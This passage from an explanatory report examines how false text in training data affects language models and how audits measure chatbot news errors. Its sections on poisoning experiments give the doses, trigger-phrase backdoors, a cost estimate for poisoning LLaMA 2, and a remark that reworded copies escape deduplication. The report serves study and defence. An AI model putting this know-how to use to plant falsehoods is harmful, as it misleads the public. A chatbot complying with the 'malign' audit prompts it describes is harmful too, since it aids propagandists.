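Some websites also refuse to send pages to particular crawlers, whatever their robots.txt file says. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. Among reputable sites, 24.8% refused ClaudeBot and 18.0% refused Anthropic-AI. Among misinformation sites, 25.6% refused ClaudeBot and 10.2% refused Anthropic-AI. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, perhaps because some hosting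 or security services block crawlers by default.

The study did not check whether crawlers obeyed the files or which sites ended up in training corpora. Li and colleagues found a fall in independent broadcasters' pages, which is better evidence that blocking has changed what Common Crawl collects. Older crawls still contain those publishers' earlier articles, and AI companies can license newer ones. The loss of reliable text should therefore be greatest for recent news and for developers who can't afford licenses.

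### Removing propaganda by website and topic

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, tried to remove propaganda from the training data for TildeOpen, the model whose filtering rules appear above. The model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues removed the propaganda in two steps.

Bergmanis and colleagues first excluded websites on public and custom blacklists, in every language. The lists included Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The researchers describe complying with the official restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

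The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda. The developers used a statistical method to sort this text into 200 groups based on which words occurred together. They then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which eliminated about 5% of the Russian documents. They did not apply this second step to other languages.

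Bergmanis and colleagues justify this on the grounds that Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and Russia also restricts what people may publish about LGBT subjects. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so a corpus of it will contain far more of the official view than people would express if they could write freely. Bergmanis and colleagues also cite NewsGuard's 2025 audit of chatbots, but this is weaker support because the audit used leading questions.

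Filtering by topic removes accurate text along with propaganda. A Russian-language fact check of a false claim about the war uses much the same words as the claim, and so does a report by a Russian journalist in exile. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances from forums and other public discussion. The model may also have less to draw on when someone asks about the war in Russian, so it might use what it learned in other languages, or it might guess. Adding web search to fill the gap may bring back the kind of sources the developers removed, as often happened with Russian questions in the Latvian election study.

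It is not known whether the filtering made TildeOpen more accurate. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train comparison models and did not test the finished model for political bias. They warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda.

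## Experiments that planted false claims in training data

Most evidence about learned misinformation, like the evidence on TildeOpen's filtering, lacks a comparison model. If a chatbot repeats a rumor that was on the web before its knowledge cutoff, it may have learned the rumor there, but it might have given the same answer anyway. Researchers can test this with a small model by training it twice, once with a false claim in the text and once with a true statement in its place. Any difference in the answers beyond the usual variation between training runs then comes from the false claim.

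The second model is necessary because extra training changes a model even when all the text is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, published in October 2026, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on text that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain. Its score on MMLU, a general test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, fell from 77.4% to 73.0%. When they instead trained the original model on text that gave Madrid, its score fell to 73.3%, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training.

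### False capitals

In their main experiment, Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models on short statements about capital cities. For the two smallest models, the text included 465 true statements about each of 11 countries. The researchers then added 1,000 more statements per country, which named the true capital in one version of the text and a false one in the other ("The capital of France is Berlin"). The false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens.

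The first tests compared the probabilities a model gave to the true and false capitals when completing a sentence about the country. After a model was trained on the false claims, the false capital was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of these direct tests.

The next experiment used a guessing game to test whether the false capital affected a decision. A simple program has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program always follows the same rule, so a different pick can only come from different answers. The table compares models trained on true and false statements.

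| Model | False capital ahead in direct tests | Game picks the false capital (true, false training) | Game picks the true capital (true, false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
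| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

Training on the false claims raised the share of decisions for the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In seven of the eight models, accuracy fell by more than that share rose, because some decisions went to a third city. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, a third city may be the best match overall.

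The game's design explains part of the gap. Only four of the seven questions distinguish the true capital from the false one, and the false capital normally needs at least three of those four answers to win. But the gap was already present in individual answers. When these questions were taken one at a time, the smallest model favored the answer that fit the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true claims. The direct test also counts a narrow lead as a win. In separate runs with the same training method, the false capital's average score was 0.61 in the smallest model and 0.57 in the next one, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie.

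A correct direct answer can be just as misleading. When trained on 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. A comparison of two models trained only on true statements found about three such switches.

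How a question is worded can also affect whether a model repeats the falsehood. One of the models answered with the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, but when told to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind, the 1.5-billion-parameter models gave a fact about the false city 63 times when they had to name the capital first, and once when they didn't. A fact-checker who suspects that a model has learned a falsehood should therefore also ask it a question whose answer depends on the claim, and have it write out the steps.

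### An arson story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that "183 arsonists were arrested" in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and only 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately.

The researchers trained a small model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B according to the appendix, but Qwen3.5 according to the main text. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers trained each version three times, then asked every model for 12 summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

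Fifteen of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that did not mention arson. The count varied a lot between the three runs, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12, while neither comparison group had more than one such answer in any run.

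Seven of the 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave it as 13, 18 or 133, so an editor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts led the model to learn the story. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
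|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people charged | 0 | 5 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The wording alone produced the arrest story, even when the number was correct. With only the inflated number, some answers gave the figure 183 but didn't mention arrests. The models had learned the two parts of the claim separately, so one could disappear while the other remained.

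At an early checkpoint, models trained on the original false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people had been charged, but by the end of training they gave it in only 3. Most of the replies that had given 183 now gave 133, which was still wrong. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Across these 96 checks, wrong results rose from 78 to 86.

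Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, which keeps the gist of a story longer than its exact figures. This comparison may overstate how well gist memory explains the numbers, because models trained on neutral text also drifted toward 133, and their wrong results rose from 55 to 68. The false posts therefore explain only part of the final error. The evidence that the arrest story persists without the number is stronger, because models trained on neutral text hardly ever produced that story.

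The corrected posts mostly kept the models from repeating the arrest story, but 18 of the 36 answers still gave a wrong number of people charged, often 14.

### What later training on the truth restored

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the models that had learned false capitals. Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not help. In one set of runs, the number of answers giving the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

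Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the chosen countries, and after the repair the true capital came out ahead in at least 96.4% of direct tests. But in the guessing game, the repaired models picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. The same models had scored between 81% and 94% before the repair, and models that had never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same repair.

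This doesn't mean that the false capitals had survived, since the game picked them on only 25 of 825 boards. The repaired models answered "yes" about half the time whether the correct answer was yes or no, so they had mostly lost the ability to answer this type of question. The comparison with the other models suggests that the earlier false training contributed to the loss, but the researchers don't know how.

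In another experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web. In this case, the repair restored 98.8% of the direct answers, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some trace of the falsehood remained. When told to use the false capital, the repaired models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models that received the same repair without the false training. These results come from three runs of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. With Llama and Gemma, the extra training also damaged models that had never trained on the false statements, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the falsehoods.

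### Medical misinformation and the tests that missed it

In a study of medical misinformation published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues found that a much smaller share of false text had an effect. The technology site TechSpot explains that they altered The Pile, a public training corpus, by adding convincing false articles that GPT-3.5 wrote on 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In the first tests, these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered corpora gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on other medical subjects.

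The researchers then reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers still increased by 4.8%. TechSpot gives the total share of answers containing incorrect information rather than the increase, and puts it at over 7%. A model trained on the original corpus would also have made some errors.

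False text that makes up 0.001% of all the training text can be a much larger share of the text on one medical subject. NYU Langone, the medical center where the researchers work, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia. Few genuine articles would discuss such a procedure, so a handful of false ones could have a strong effect.

The altered models scored about as well as the unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks. Tian and Rizoiu's research suggests that a benchmark can miss a learned falsehood because hardly any of its questions concern the claim, and even those that do may not bring it out. They trained a model on text that placed the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left, and it then favored the false location in all 12 of their targeted tests. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the model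 correctly answered the two that ask where it is.

### How much false text is needed

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to teach models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, while 100 were not. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At the largest size, the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training tokens. The 250-document figure is the most widely quoted in this area, but the documents were not designed to make the models assert a false claim.

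No other text in the corpus continues the trigger phrase differently. A false claim usually competes with true statements on the same subject, so the amount of true text should matter too. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the mix of true and false statements. They trained Qwen2.5 models of up to seven billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest.

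| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100% false statements, but the detailed results don't support that figure for an even mix. Between a quarter and a third of the answers typically matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, the share of false answers at the two lower doses was about the same as the share of false statements in the training text, or somewhat lower, as frequency matching would predict. However, a model's preference on a given fact often stayed the same for a long time and then switched abruptly.

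Two other studies counted documents per claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents averaging about 500 tokens each. It found that a false claim typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and that less plausible claims needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted false facts 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500. The studies used different claims and tests, so the figures don't give a common threshold.

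The variety of the planted documents matters as well as their number. When *Believe It or Not* repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones, a measure of how far the model accepted one implausible claim fell from 80% to 50%. More plausible claims scored well even with the smaller set. A propaganda campaign that rewords an implausible story should therefore have more effect than one that copies it, and reworded copies are also less likely to be removed as duplicates.

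The bushfire experiment needed far less text, only 4,500 tokens across 100 false passages, perhaps because the model's earlier training data contained little about the police figures. Many documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, but few report how many people the police charged over particular fires. Results for well-known facts may therefore overstate how much text it takes to teach a model a false claim about an obscure event.

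### Whether the falsehood survives post-training

In most of these experiments, the researchers added the false text after pretraining and tested the model soon afterward. Commercial chatbots are trained on a huge corpus with false web pages mixed in, and then go through a long period of post-training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. Some of the planted text reversed factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. They then post-trained the models on example answers and human preferences. The models still favored the false side of the comparisons more than models without the planted text did, and the largest one wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

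Zhang and colleagues used a large dose in absolute terms, 100 million tokens for at most 100 comparisons. That is at least a million tokens per comparison, similar to the amount in *Believe It or Not*. They also tried much smaller doses, but only to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, so they did not find the minimum dose needed to plant false claims.

They wrote the planted text as conversations between a user and an assistant, which may have helped its effect survive later tuning. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with company preferences, tuning removed the effect from the largest model when the planted text looked like ordinary comments. But in the medical study, later instruction tuning did not remove the harm, according to TechSpot. Post-training can weaken a learned falsehood, but developers can't rely on it.

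### From small models to commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots use much larger models than most of these experiments did, and the results on size are too inconsistent to predict confidently how models that large would behave. Among the three Qwen2.5 models in the guessing game, the larger ones made fewer decisions based on the false capital. But Gemma, with nine billion parameters, was affected more than Llama models with three and eight billion. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by size for false comparisons, and the largest model in Churina and colleagues' experiments had the highest rate of false answers.

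*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in 2025, reports that versions of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o trained further on poisoned medical examples scored close to clean versions on standard benchmarks. This suggests that ordinary tests could miss the problem in a large chatbot too. But the researchers supplied the false examples directly to the model, while someone who publishes false web pages has to rely on a developer collecting them and on the pages getting through the developer's filters.

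Alber and colleagues calculated that an attack like theirs on Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for under $100. The articles would total 20 million tokens, or about 500 each, which is 0.001% of the model's two trillion training tokens. The estimate covers only the cost of writing, and it assumes that all the articles reach the training corpus and that the same percentage would have the same effect in a much larger model.

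The experiments show that training on false text can cause a model to repeat a claim even when the question doesn't mention it, and that the effect can survive some forms of post-training. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. The training sets with the most extreme amounts of false text are unlike any ordinary web corpus, which would also contain far more true text about a well-known capital city. The results probably apply best to obscure claims that many pages repeat in similar terms and few pages correct.

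When ChatGPT or Claude gives a false answer, outsiders can't train a second copy of the model without the suspected pages to see whether the answer changes. The companies could. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless test material in different amounts in their large training runs and measure how much of its effect remains in the finished model.

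## How often chatbots get the news wrong

Researchers estimate how often the chatbots people use give false answers about the news by auditing them, which means asking them a fixed set of news questions and grading the answers. Experiments on small models can't provide this estimate. Headline error rates in audits published since the start of 2025 range from 4% to 90%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

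### How auditors design a test

The share of answers with problems can vary severalfold depending on the questions asked. In the European Broadcasting Union's study with the BBC, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often chatbots get the news wrong. A neutral question asks whether something happened, while a leading question assumes that it did and asks why. Some auditors write prompts as a propagandist might, for example by asking for a social media post that presents a false claim as news.

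Auditors then have to choose which product to test. Many send their questions through an API, which connects software directly to a model. This is quicker than typing into an app, but the app may have a different system prompt and extra safeguards. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 audit that used APIs. A Meta spokesperson said this made the results "meaningless". Proof News replied that many voters unknowingly use these models through apps that other companies build on the APIs.

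The broadcasters' journalists graded answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, according to DW. The startup Forum AI instead used AI judges to grade the 12,542 answers in *Introducing NewsBench*, after adjusting the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. It found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers. Since the judges disagreed with the experts more often than that, the true error rate could be quite different.

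Finally, the auditor decides what counts as an error. Forum AI's best-known result, that 90% of answers about elections were flawed, counts political bias and poor sources as flaws. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the share with a factual error as nearly 36%. Some tests don't measure errors at all. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three of six chatbots summarized news from banned Russian outlets on request, but those summaries can be accurate.

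The reported rate also depends on whether the auditor counts answers or individual claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* mentions a study of Google's AI Overviews in which about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. If each answer made ten claims, and each claim independently had that chance of being unsupported, an auditor could report either that 11% of claims were unsupported or that 69% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

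### What 22 broadcasters found

The European Broadcasting Union's study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four chatbots 30 questions chosen from those their audiences had asked. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing.

The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the chatbots' answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

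| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's 76% mostly reflects failures to show where its information came from, such as giving no links or naming a source that didn't support the claim. On accuracy, all four chatbots had significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini was about as accurate as its rivals. Poor sourcing is a serious fault for a fact-checker, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of Gemini's answers were false.

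The broadcasters asked the chatbots to use their own material where possible, which may have raised the number of sourcing errors. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since chatbots use their journalism and may take away their readers. The report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content.

The BBC had carried out a similar test in December 2024. The Decoder reports that 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) in that round to 37% (of 237) in the later one. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this drop of 14 percentage points is about 6 to 22 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

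The improvement in accuracy is less clear. The rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, and the same calculation puts the change between a 1-point rise and a 13-point fall. Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The evidence of progress is stronger for context, where significant issues fell from 22% to 13%, and for separating fact from opinion, where they fell from 12% to 3%.

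The questions, some definitions and the products also changed between the rounds. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. If paid versions are usually better, this change would have hidden some of the improvement.

### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard runs the best-known recurring audit. For each edition, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, its analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and give each chatbot three prompts per claim: one neutral, one leading and one "malign" prompt meant to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network used the same three styles.

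The analysts put each answer in one of three categories. A "debunk" refutes the claim, a "non-response" neither refutes nor repeats it, and "misinformation" repeats it, with or without a caveat.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2024 and August 2025. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the results for July 2025. The table's debunk rates for the two Augusts are 100% minus the other categories.

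| Audit | Misinformation | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate for January 2026 was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its public announcement of that edition gives no rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full report.

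As in the Pravda audit, the headline rates combine the three kinds of prompt. An overall rate of 35% could mean 5% for neutral prompts, 40% for leading ones and 60% for malign ones. Only the neutral and leading rates are of much use to an editor who wants to know how often chatbots mislead readers who ask about the news. A person who sends a malign prompt already knows that the claim is false, so a chatbot that complies is helping a propagandist, not misleading the user. In *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*, an audit of the French chatbot Le Chat, the malign prompts asked for the claim in a form that people could share, such as a caption or a breaking news story.

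NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug". NewsGuard argues that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and that propagandists use them to produce false stories. This is a good reason to test such prompts but not to average their results with those from neutral prompts.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It offers AI developers red-teaming, which means attacking a product to find its weaknesses, and advertises that this cuts failures by two thirds or more. The monitor's public page promotes the service next to the 35% result, and a high failure rate helps sell it. This is a reason to want the prompts and answers published in full, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. NewsGuard says it has given researchers examples on request.

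None of the ten companies in the August 2025 audit replied to NewsGuard's request for comment, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*.

### How much 30 answers can show

NewsGuard usually publishes only the average for all the chatbots, but in August 2025 it also published a rate for each one. Inflection's chatbot had the highest, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Euronews (2025) gives 40% for ChatGPT and Meta, 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. The Decoder gives Gemini's rate as 16.67%, or 5 answers out of 30, a sample too small to justify two decimal places.

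Suppose a chatbot gives 10 false answers to 30 prompts. The observed rate p is 33%, but another 30 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different rate. A common way to calculate a 95% range, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. With p = 1/3 and n = 30, this becomes (0.397 ± 0.180) / 1.128, or about 19% to 51%. For Gemini's 5 false answers the range is 7% to 34%, and for Claude's 3 it is 3% to 26%. These ranges overlap so much that the audit can't show which of the two was better.

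Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 30 answers are independent. NewsGuard's 30 prompts cover only ten claims. If a chatbot has found a good fact check of one claim, it will probably get all three prompts about that claim right. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of answers:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per claim and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same claim. NewsGuard doesn't publish ρ, but the table shows how different values would affect a rate of 33%.

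| Correlation ρ | Effective number of answers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 19–51% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15–58% |
| 1 | 10 | 13–63% |

Testing more chatbots doesn't make up for testing few claims. In August 2025, ten chatbots gave 300 answers, but all were about the same ten claims. If those claims happened to be hard, every chatbot would have done worse. This may be why the misinformation rate rose from 20% in July to 35% in August, since the whole industry is unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. NewsGuard's headline was that the rate had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Comparing July with July would have shown a rise from about 18% to 20%, assuming the rate in July 2024 was similar to that in August 2024.

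### Fewer refusals, more false answers

The clearest change in NewsGuard's figures is the fall in how often chatbots declined to answer, from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about events after their knowledge cutoffs but also gave them unreliable pages to repeat.

The BBC also found that chatbots refused fewer questions over time, from 3% in the first round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the 2025 study. But 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round came from Gemini, so most of the fall reflects a change in one product.

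Whether chatbots got better or worse depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. NewsGuard also reports a "fail rate", which counts both false answers and non-responses. Chatbots improved by that measure, with the fail rate falling from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025 and the debunk rate correspondingly rising from 51% to 65%.

One way to combine the debunk and false-answer rates is to give one point for each debunk, nothing for a non-response and a penalty of k points for each false answer. Per hundred prompts, the chatbots then score 51 − 18k in 2024 and 65 − 35k in 2025. The scores are equal when k is about 0.82, and the 2024 score is higher when k is larger. The 2024 chatbots therefore did better by this measure if a false answer does at least as much harm as a debunk does good. With a penalty of 3, the score falls from −3 in 2024 to −40 in 2025.

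The broadcasters left refusals out of their results, so a chatbot that declined every difficult question would have done well in their study but badly on NewsGuard's fail rate.

### Chatbots against search engines

Most audits don't measure whether a person would do better without a chatbot. NPR and NewsGuard tested this in July 2026 and published the results in August. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude), while NPR entered them in four search engines.

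NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was right from the start, examined the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the correct conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and an answer in between was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

For the comparison, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was generous to search engines, because one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass, even though a user might not click on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

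The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so their rates aren't based on the same questions. An editor who reads that "AI" handled propaganda well or badly needs to know which kind of product the auditors tested.

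Muddled answers can still mislead. When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that official confirmation was missing. NewsGuard would count this answer as misinformation because it repeats the claim, even with a caveat, but NPR left it out of the comparison with search engines.

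Google said its products had done well but disagreed with the method, arguing that some "failed" answers gave useful context and that the questions were rare in normal use. Microsoft said its answers rely on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Meta described how it filters training data and trains its models for safety, and OpenAI referred to its published rules on using reliable sources. Anthropic said Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed. NPR had found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones.

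### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact used only neutral questions. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterward. In five months they found 39 major errors.

The published list has 33 errors from before publication and 6 from after it. Many entries name several models, so the number of wrong answers is higher than 39. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok dropped a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

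These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. The drop from 33 errors to 6 also doesn't show how much the fact checks helped, since other outlets may have covered the same claims in the meantime and some answers would have changed by chance. Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's article, which is better evidence that the fact checks helped.

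Both OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used APIs. OpenAI also said it mattered that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. This is a fair point, since a model that can't open a link has to judge a picture without seeing it. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already online, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier. X did not reply.

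### The effect of a false premise

Leading questions have little effect in some audits and a large effect in others. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, ISD's de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 questions about American elections to six models in June 2026. A quarter were leading questions about disputed matters such as noncitizen voting and ballot box security. All six models refuted most of the false claims in English, and none affirmed more than 4%.

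In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 questions, in six languages, about each day's BBC stories. Models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% right when the researchers subtly altered a fact in the question. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

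The kind of falsehood probably explains much of this difference. Journalists and officials have debunked claims of election fraud many times, so a chatbot can find a refutation by search or may have learned one in training. But nobody has debunked a detail that a researcher altered that morning, so the chatbot has to find the original report and compare it with the question to notice the change. A reader who misremembers a name or a number creates the same problem.

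A low score in this test can mean that a model accepted the false premise or that it failed to find the right answer. The model that detected the most false premises, 80% of them, came second in accuracy to one that detected only 59% but was better at finding the correct facts.

The high scores on ordinary questions also need some caution. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, but it had also written the questions. Each question offered five answers, so blind guessing would get 20% right, but models without search got 51% to 61% right on news from after their knowledge cutoffs. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. BBC stories are also easier to find than most local news. Even so, the best systems did much better than the 70% to 80% that earlier researchers had reported on similar tests.

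### Election audits in autumn 2026

Most of the audits published in autumn 2026 concerned the American midterm elections. Besides its leading questions, ISD asked chatbots ordinary ones about registration, identification and postal voting in ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% contained outdated or false information. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete.

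de la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also asked each question only once and mostly used APIs.

The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, puts the share of outdated or inaccurate answers about voting at 13.9%. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled voters, for example by making them miss a deadline. The 13.9% rate is close to ISD's 12%, which suggests that rates can agree fairly well when auditors ask similar questions and count similar errors. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

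*The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report that 48% of the guides did not give the congressional district. Of the other 52%, 22% gave the wrong one, so about 11% of all guides had a wrong district.

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) counts the 48% of guides that left out the district as errors, which makes the chatbots look more than four times as likely to give a wrong district as they were. But reporting only the 11% that gave a wrong district makes them look more useful than they were, since only about 41% gave the right one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors on this question mainly because they usually left the district out.

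After the *Post* contacted the companies, Amazon paused its Alexa chatbot's ability to write voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change ChatGPT's answers. Repeating the test a week later might therefore give different results, even though the audit was accurate when the reporters carried it out.

### Why the rates don't describe ordinary use

The ranking of chatbots changes with the test. The table gives error rates from four audits, each with its own definition of an error.

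| Audit and what it counted | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025: repeated a circulating false claim | 40% | 10% | 17% |
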